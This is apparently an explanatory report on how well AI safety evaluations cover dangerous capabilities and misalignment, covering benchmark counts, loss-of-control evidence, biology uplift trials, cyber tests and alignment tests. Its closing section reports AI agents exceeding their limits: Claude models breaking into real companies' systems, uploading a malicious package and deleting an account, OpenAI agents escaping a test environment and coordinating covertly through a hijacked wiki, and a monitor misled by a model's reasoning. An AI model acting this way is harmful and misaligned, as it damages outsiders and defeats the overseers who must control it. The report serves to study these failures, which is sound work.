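The large question counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover these dangers. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to any factual question counted as a hallucination, and 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories under the four systemic risks, only 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, related to loss of control. Even that share is too high, because 813 of the 844 were labelled as testing misalignment, and most of those ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams.

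### How well the counts hold up

Some of the classifications look wrong. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of a set of academic questions. The count for MMLU is also odd. It is listed as 115,700 questions, but the test itself has 15,908. The larger figure probably includes about 100,000 practice questions from older datasets that people download along with the test. These would inflate the total and make every rare category look rarer.

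Neither problem affects the zeros, but the check on Gemini's sorting doesn't confirm them. If the final counts are roughly right, a sample of 597 would usually contain none of the 48 cyber and CBRN questions, so the check couldn't show how well Gemini recognised them. MMLU has whole subjects on virology and computer security, and the count of these questions depends on how Gemini separated ordinary knowledge from knowledge useful for an attack. The zeros are still believable, because these six benchmarks consist of questions and none gives a model an overseer to evade.

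The choice of benchmarks matters more than the sorting. Prandi and colleagues list a biology test from the organisation SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used, but they left it out of the analysis. They say they concentrated on the benchmarks developers most often disclose, yet they included BBQ and TruthfulQA, which also had only two users each, and Humanity's Last Exam, which had none. They may not have had access to SecureBio's questions.

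Other specialist tests already existed. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, came out in 2024. The thousand WMDP questions in the statistical study described earlier would outnumber the 48 cyber and CBRN questions by about 20 to 1. Researchers had also published tests of self-replication and of deceiving overseers before *Bench-2-CoP* reported that none of its six benchmarks contained questions about them. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission confidential specialist tests, but say the public can't use these to hold anyone to account. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not support their statement that developers are "flying blind".

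A later survey found more coverage by looking specifically for safety tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and found material for all four of the code's risks, including loss of control, though they describe the coverage as uneven. The gap that *Bench-2-CoP* measured is therefore mostly in general-purpose suites.

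### Why a question count is a poor measure

To replicate itself, an agent would have to copy its files to another computer, obtain the money or access to keep running there, and recover from failures. A benchmark could include a thousand questions about these steps without showing whether a model can carry them out in sequence. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, independently, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. An agent with the same knowledge that notices and repairs its mistakes could do much better. One realistic attempt would reveal more about whether a model can complete the sequence than the thousand questions would, but it would be only one item in a count of test items.

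The number of tasks still matters. If an agent fails all of ten comparable tasks, its true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A suite of ten long tasks may therefore test an ability that a question set misses but be too small to rule that ability out.

### The evidence on loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of the tests instead of counting them. They used published accounts of how people might lose control of an AI system to identify eight properties that would contribute to this. They then chose 19 studies from existing surveys and online searches up to August 2025. They favoured influential studies that explicitly discussed loss of control, and mostly left out blog posts and tests of a single model.

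Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A study that failed any of these tests counted as "speculative". Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 assessments.

| Property | For | Against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | weakly plausible |
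| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is scored) | 2 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | 0 | weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 3 | 3 | weakly implausible |

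"Weakly plausible" means that there is some supporting evidence of limited quality, not that the risk is small. Uuk and colleagues found converging support for strategic deception and reward hacking, but the case for deception is much stronger. Under stricter ratings, deception remained weakly plausible, while reward hacking and the four other weakly plausible properties became speculative.

The evidence was mixed on self-replication and situational awareness. Pan and colleagues ran a few integrated scenarios and found signs that models could replicate themselves, while Black and colleagues tested many separate subtasks and found that models fell short. Neither team had an agent copy itself and keep running against realistic obstacles without human help. On situational awareness, a model that recognises a public test may understand its circumstances or may have seen the questions in training.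 The strongest of the 19 studies tried to separate these explanations and found evidence against situational awareness.

No study earned the top rating for how well its results apply outside the experiment, and only one earned it for covering the whole of the property it tested. Many experiments told the model to pursue a goal or put it in an artificial crisis. In Lynch and colleagues' self-preservation scenarios, for instance, the model could keep its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. Uuk and colleagues also point out that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be irresponsible to run.

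They also point out that all these studies tested language models through text, where deception takes the form of misleading statements. A planning system with a different architecture might deceive people by withholding data or tampering with its surroundings, and existing tests could miss that. This is a direct argument for the Safety claim, but it is untested because they had no such system.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that choosing influential studies probably favoured striking positive results. All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Both would tend to make the evidence look stronger, so the cautious ratings are more credible. But the studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so the ratings are weak evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026.

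### Which safety tests developers publish

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, checked which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It covered nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and responsible use, so there were 63 possible results of each kind. Developers had reported 36 of the capability results but only five of the safety results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and four of the seven models had no safety results.

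An empty entry shows only that the developer did not publish a result on that benchmark. Stanford HAI notes that companies run their own safety tests but rarely report them in a form that allows comparison. Similarly, a subject can have many benchmark questions and still receive little attention from developers. *Bench-2-CoP* found more than 56,000 questions on bias, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports and found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining.

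The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes unshared tests into account, because its seven expert reviewers also consider companies' own evaluations and survey answers. On risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index singles out xAI for having no data on whether its models can do AI research, one of the categories for which *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions. These grades are judgements, but they suggest coverage varies more between companies than a survey of public benchmarks can show.

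Broad coverage doesn't show whether a model is safe, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have been unable to do so for some of their own models.

### Format, cost, secrecy and demand

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the format does not explain the shortage of weapons and cyber questions in MMLU, whose designers could have included more. The format is an obstacle to testing whether a model will evade oversight, because a model can correctly describe how to disable a safeguard and never do it. Testing the behaviour requires a safeguard that the model could disable.

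Some newer benchmarks test how models behave in scenarios. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent works in a simulated office over several turns, and a user might ask it to change a settings file so that a model can be deployed without human approval or, in a weapons scenario, to delete a rule that flags restricted biological agents for review. Neither task requires the designers to publish dangerous knowledge, so changing a benchmark's format can also reduce the need for secrecy. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, including some about scheming and about whether a model accepts correction.

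Emmerson and colleagues' results show how much a benchmark's format can affect safety scores. They gave 18 models harmful requests both as reworded questions and inside simulated workplaces with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. On the reworded questions, Qwen 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, 80.3 to 79.3. In the simulated workplaces, Qwen fell to 64.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88.1, a gap that a safety team using only the questions would have missed. A human judge thought that 28 of 32 sampled scenarios preserved the original harm, so changes to the requests probably account for only part of this reversal.

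The effect of cost is harder to assess. Emmerson and colleagues name cost as a limit on their coverage, and a simulated workplace takes more effort to build than a multiple-choice question. But none of these surveys compares the cost of building the two, so the share of the gap due to cost is unknown.

Secrecy discourages new tests and also hides existing ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with selected bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that even outside evaluators often get limited access to the model and little time.

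Some of the gap also seems to come from a lack of demand for the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Microsoft's safety framework covered weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy but left out persuasion and loss of control. Microsoft's staff therefore had less reason to test for those two. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that disclosures about social impacts got low priority unless they helped with sales or legal compliance. After the EU published its code, researchers built at least two public projects around its categories, *Boiling the Frog* and Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard.

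Tests of replication and scheming appeared in 2024 and 2025, as models became able to act as agents. The abilities of existing models probably influenced this timing. In 2020, GPT-3 would have failed every time if asked to copy itself to another computer, and a benchmark that every model fails can't rank them. If designers wait to build a test for a dangerous task until models can attempt it, the test may be ready only after the ability has begun to appear.

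## Dangerous-capability tests compared with human trials and real events

Safety teams cannot let someone attempt a biological attack to find out whether a model would help, so they test something safer and assume that the result carries over to the real danger. Trials with human subjects and events outside the laboratory can check that assumption, and so far they have revealed errors in both directions. Biology question sets made the models of mid-2025 look more useful to untrained people than they were in laboratory work, while older cybersecurity benchmarks did not show part of a jump in ability in 2026.

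### From a feared harm to a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the usual steps in a dangerous-capability test and the assumptions behind them. For example, a developer may fear that an untrained person could make a biological weapon with a chat model's advice. The safety team describes this threat, including what the person would need from the model. It then looks for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, such as working out why an experiment failed. To measure the precursor, the team writes a proxy task, a safe stand-in that it can grade. Testers then try to get the model's best performance on that task. If the score reaches a threshold, the developer has to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release.

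| Step | Example | Assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An untrained person follows a chat model's advice | The model does harm through text that a human reads |
| Precursor | Explaining failed experiments | The model will learn this before it can help with the whole project |
| Proxy task | Expert questions about experiments | A model that fails the questions can't give dangerous help |
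| Elicitation | Good prompts, tools and several attempts | Testers get as much from the model as an attacker would |
| Threshold | The average expert's score | There is still time to act once the model reaches it |

The assumption about the proxy task is very demanding, because a model's failure is reassuring only if every route to the harm requires the skill that the task tests. The assumption about the precursor is also hard to support. People usually learn simple laboratory skills before difficult ones, but Barnett and Thiergart know of no good method for showing that a model will do the same. A single improvement could also produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, giving testers no warning.

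They list architecture changes among the things testers would have to track to forecast a future model's abilities. An order of learning observed in transformers might not hold for a different design. Designing tests around existing models could plausibly cause a safety problem in this way, but they give no example of a model that gained an ability without first showing its expected precursor. They also think developers could eventually justify most of these assumptions for misuse by people, because testers would only have to outdo the attackers. They see no way to justify them for a system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human had considered.

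An invented example shows how much the value of a test result depends on elicitation. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. With good prompting, a dangerous model would pass the proxy task 80% of the time and a harmless one 10%. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. But if poor prompting means that a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 9%, which tells the team almost nothing. Even with good prompting, a pass raises the chance only to 47%, because the team started out thinking that the model was probably harmless.

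### Biology questions that models answer better than experts

The Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known proxy task of this kind, contains questions that virologists wrote about practical problems in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR points out that developers could cite scores on such tests as a reason to think the risk was low only while models scored below experts. A score above the experts' does not show how much a model would help someone in practice.

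The response format may partly explain the models' success. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On 350 virology questions, every model OpenAI compared scored above the human average of 40%. For the other test, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols as short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. Every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. The tests differ in subject as well as format, so the contrast is only weak evidence that format matters.

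Developers sometimes trim a test to fit a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only 107 of the Virology Capabilities Test's 279 questions, because the other 172 require images, and warns readers not to treat the score as a result on the full test. Leaving out those questions is reasonable if a model cannot take in images, but the score then does not measure performance on problems that a person has to diagnose by eye.

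*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, found that many older tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which suggests that models are improving on more than easy textbook questions. The difficult tasks should also matter more for real-world risk, but that link is theoretical.

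Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people, which the model's own score does not show, by comparing people who have its help with people who do not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six benchmarks, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding problems, each with either language models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

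People with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The conditions somewhat favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

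### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

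The participants worked alone on five tasks, with goals but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
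| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference, so the result is compatible with the models considerably lowering the success rate, having no effect or substantially raising it. The trial had too few successes to narrow this range. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

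Other results suggested a smaller benefit. People with access to language models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps across the procedures. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, and estimated that access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But it makes a fourfold improvement, like the one on the computer-based questions, look unlikely for these models and tasks.

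Other evidence from physical laboratories is limited. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only ten novices. The group with language models did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result of the larger trial surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak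 in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Why the questions overstated the help

Hong and colleagues suggest that question sets give inaccurate results because experts write the questions. An expert's question already contains the right technical terms and the relevant details of what went wrong. A novice may not know which details matter and may not recognise a bad answer. A score on expert questions is therefore a better measure of how much a model could help an expert than of how much it could help a novice.

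The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Forty per cent of participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

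In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) questioned whether the trial confirmed, as many people thought, that hands-on skill is the main obstacle for novices. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked at the DNA task. It begins with selecting suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied list, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

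However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people used suitable pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Among them, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) for the whole group. These 29 may also have been more careful workers, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Even so, the models' bad advice seems to have been a substantial part of the problem.

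Bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at RAND and the biosecurity test developer SecureBio, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and cope better with badly written prompts. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue from their own laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse. Neither study replaces a new trial. The 2025 result is good evidence that question sets overstated how much the tested models helped novices, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

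The trial might also have understated the danger at the time. A member of the research team, writing for METR, notes that participants may have been slow to learn to use the models, and that outside developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model. But the work was easier than a real attempt, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

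Trained scientists could also misuse a model. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, made public by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Trained people may need far less help than novices and can judge the answers they get, so neither the novices' failure nor a high score on a question set establishes how much a model would help them. In October 2026, University of Virginia researchers received $3.4 million to study how benchmark scores relate to real laboratory ability, according to *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (UVA School of Data Science, 2026).

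### Biological models and laboratory robots

Some AI systems in biology do not converse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 among the models that predict the structures of biological molecules. These models take in data such as protein or DNA sequences and produce structures or new sequences, so a test made of written questions cannot measure what they do. This is the clearest gap in biology that comes from designing tests around models that converse.

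A chat model can operate a specialised biological model by turning a user's request into the right input, running the model and interpreting the result. A person using both might gain abilities that neither system has alone, and testing the two separately could miss them. Barnett and Thiergart also raise the possibility that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify threats that human testers would not think to look for.

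Test designers have begun to look beyond chat models. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a benchmark called ABLE, which tests whether agents can use biological AI models for parts of a longer project. It reports that the agents were effective at using protein-design tools but inconsistent in applying them. ABLE covers an agent's use of specialised tools, but not the full range of what those tools can do.

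Tests of agents can also err in the opposite direction from question sets, by understating what a model can do. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for agents, researchers had a language model write programs for assembling harmless pieces of DNA with a laboratory robot, then ran them on a real robot. All three attempts worked, a better success rate than the model had achieved in simulation.

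The researchers think the difference came from the procedure. In the simulated test, the model did not always check its program, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, people ran the program, showed the model any error message and let it try again, and the model usually corrected the mistake at once. The size of the difference is uncertain, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. But a robot removes some of the manual work that the novices struggled with, so the novices' results are a weaker guide to what a well-equipped laboratory could do with an agent.

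### Cyber puzzles and Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity tests have traditionally relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from human hacking competitions. The player must find a weakness in a small system and use it to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each puzzle is self-contained and solvable, and a program can check the answer. Cybench, a popular benchmark, contains 40 such puzzles from four competitions.

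Attacking a real organisation takes longer than solving a puzzle. The attacker has to find a flaw in software that may not have one, turn it into an exploit (a working way to misuse the flaw), and often move through several computers. Small differences between models on puzzles can therefore correspond to large differences in real attacks. If one model succeeds at 95% of steps and another at 98%, and each step is independent, the first completes a 30-step attack 21% of the time and the second 55%.

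This question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and reached one conclusion about the model's ability to find flaws and a different one about its ability to exploit them.

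The evidence of a jump in AI models' ability to exploit security flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale, using a method similar to that of its general capabilities index. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

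Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal, partly because several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too easy to separate the strongest models. Mythos Preview, for example, had nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench. Newer benchmarks left more room for improvement. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages' code, and awards points for each level of control a model gains. Some people also thought the models were equal because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

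The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar pattern in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, with continued improvement on capture-the-flag puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Forecasts based on earlier models had also twice been too low. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. AISI shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

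Epoch AI could not say how large the advance in finding flaws was, because most of the benchmarks tell the model where a flaw is or what it does, and the tests of finding flaws in source code were saturated. It therefore looked at real discoveries. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws in public records was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

Those large figures coincided with a rise in spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models for Project Glasswing, so organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several flaws Anthropic had presented as examples, although recognising a flaw may be easier than discovering it in a large program.

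Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than those tools. But Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. Both reports can be accurate, since a new model has little left to find in code that other tools have already cleaned. A fairer comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same code.

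Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This can make a large practical difference because people have to check what a model reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) likewise describes early users who relied on people to direct the models and confirm their findings. In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment of a cyber test.

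### How weak elicitation hides ability

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation might raise the score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark for exploiting software flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of the items of one common type. When researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model a better scaffold, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

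A safety team that had relied on the original score would have badly underestimated the model. Testers had assumed people would use it to answer questions, but an attacker could use it as an agent that runs programs and learns from the results. Tests designed for the way people currently use models can go out of date this way even when the models stay the same.

Test results also depend on how many attempts an agent gets. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. OpenAI scores some of its simulated attacks by whether any of 16 attempts succeeds, while many other cyber benchmarks average the results of single attempts. Counting any success makes sense when an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it would exaggerate the danger if one failed attempt alerted the defenders.

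Expert elicitation is also an incomplete measure of risk, because a model's best performance doesn't show what a typical user would achieve with it. In the computer-based trial, novices using the models achieved less than the models did alone. Developers need both figures, since the best performance is the relevant one for a skilled attacker or an autonomous agent, while a trial with ordinary users is more informative about the much larger number of people without special skills.

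### False alarms and timely warnings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. The report says these tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The results with novices fit that description well, but the Naptime example does not, so a team cannot correct for the gap just by lowering every score.

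Tests that overstate a danger can still lead to sensible decisions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues recount that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category partly because the company's small trials found that the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. The later laboratory trial, which included that model, suggests that it gave novices at most modest help with physical work.

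Whether this was a false alarm depends on the test's purpose. The question sets probably overstated the danger in mid-2025, but as an early warning they gave developers time to build and try out safeguards, which METR says can take months. The safeguards also led to unnecessary refusals for some legitimate users. Waiting for a clear result from a laboratory trial would have prevented some of those refusals, but it could have left developers without working safeguards when a more capable model arrived.

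In a similar case, Anthropic recognised Mythos Preview's abilities before general release and restricted access, so testing did give a warning in time. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security practitioners had reacted more calmly than governments, and that some thought the response overblown. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the fears were wrong, because the restrictions were meant to prevent one. GPT-5.5 was released without a catastrophe, which is somewhat better evidence because its abilities were close to those of the early version of Mythos Preview.

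By late June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, understood the agencies to believe that no one could keep such abilities from attackers any longer. Those who raised the early alarm may therefore have correctly predicted that AI would make cyber threats worse, but misjudged how soon.

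### Which gaps come from fitting tests to current models

One way to identify the cause of a gap is to ask whether it would remain if the leading models had a different architecture. Written questions cannot test a model that takes in protein sequences, so that gap comes from designing tests around chat models. The missing evidence about images has the same cause when a developer removes image questions because its model cannot process them. Puzzle sets designed for earlier models are a milder example, because designers had already built harder benchmarks by the time Epoch AI reviewed the evidence.

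No good test measures how well a model finds unknown software flaws, because a benchmark needs an answer key and nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. If a model reports a new flaw, a person has to check whether it is real. The same problem would arise with a model of any architecture, or with a human security researcher.

Time and staff were greater obstacles to human trials than money. METR puts the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were at work. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the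 faster tests that developers can run on every model.

A developer can quickly rerun a question set on a new model, whatever its architecture, whereas a trial needs new participants. This advantage shrinks if models outscore the experts within months, because the questions then no longer provide their main reassurance and developers have to pay for harder ones.

Secrecy and law account for other gaps. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could help with every stage of developing a weapon. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and consulted biosecurity and national security experts before publishing. Attacking other people's computers without permission is a crime, so cyber testers have to build imitation networks, which may lack the defenders and disorder of real ones. The *International AI Safety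 Report 2026* notes that developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. A test that seems to be missing may therefore only be unpublished, as with the question counts in *Bench-2-CoP*.

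## Alignment tests compared with behaviour found by other means

The result of an alignment evaluation depends on the situations the testers choose. A model that behaves well in a thousand test conversations may still behave badly in a kind of situation that nobody thought to include. Users, investigators and company records have exposed at least two serious problems that developers' tests missed: excessive flattery by a 2025 version of ChatGPT, and attacks on real companies by Claude models in 2026. Developers have since added tests for both, and now use language models to generate a wider range of scenarios.

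### What the tests assume about the model

Common alignment tests make five assumptions, and some existing or proposed systems break each of them.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The test involves one model | Teams of agents that exchange messages |
| A short conversation is enough | Agents that work for many hours |
| A script covers the relevant situations | Agents that reach systems the designer did not plan for |
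| Written reasoning shows why the model acts | Models that reason without text or leave things out |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Models that recognise tests |

Much of the evidence comes from four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Claude models were taking capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests against fictional targets. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into outsiders' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past runs. Its audits before release had not revealed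 that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking only its intended target. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. A test that stopped after a few hundred actions would have recorded nothing wrong. Even if the chance that an action is harmful stays constant at 1 in 1,000, a 50-action test has only about a 5% chance of catching one, compared with 86% for a 2,000-action test.

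Each of these incidents involved a single copy of a model, so a test of one model could in principle have caught them. Such a test could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated with each other, because an agent tested alone has no partners to write to. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that the agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also created an account that looked like the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in the name.

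Scripted scenarios have revealed many failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four kinds of failure in high-stakes simulations, including agents that secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. A scripted scenario can show that a failure is possible, but only in a situation somebody has thought of. Anthropic, for example, had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area.

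Testers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, on the record of the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

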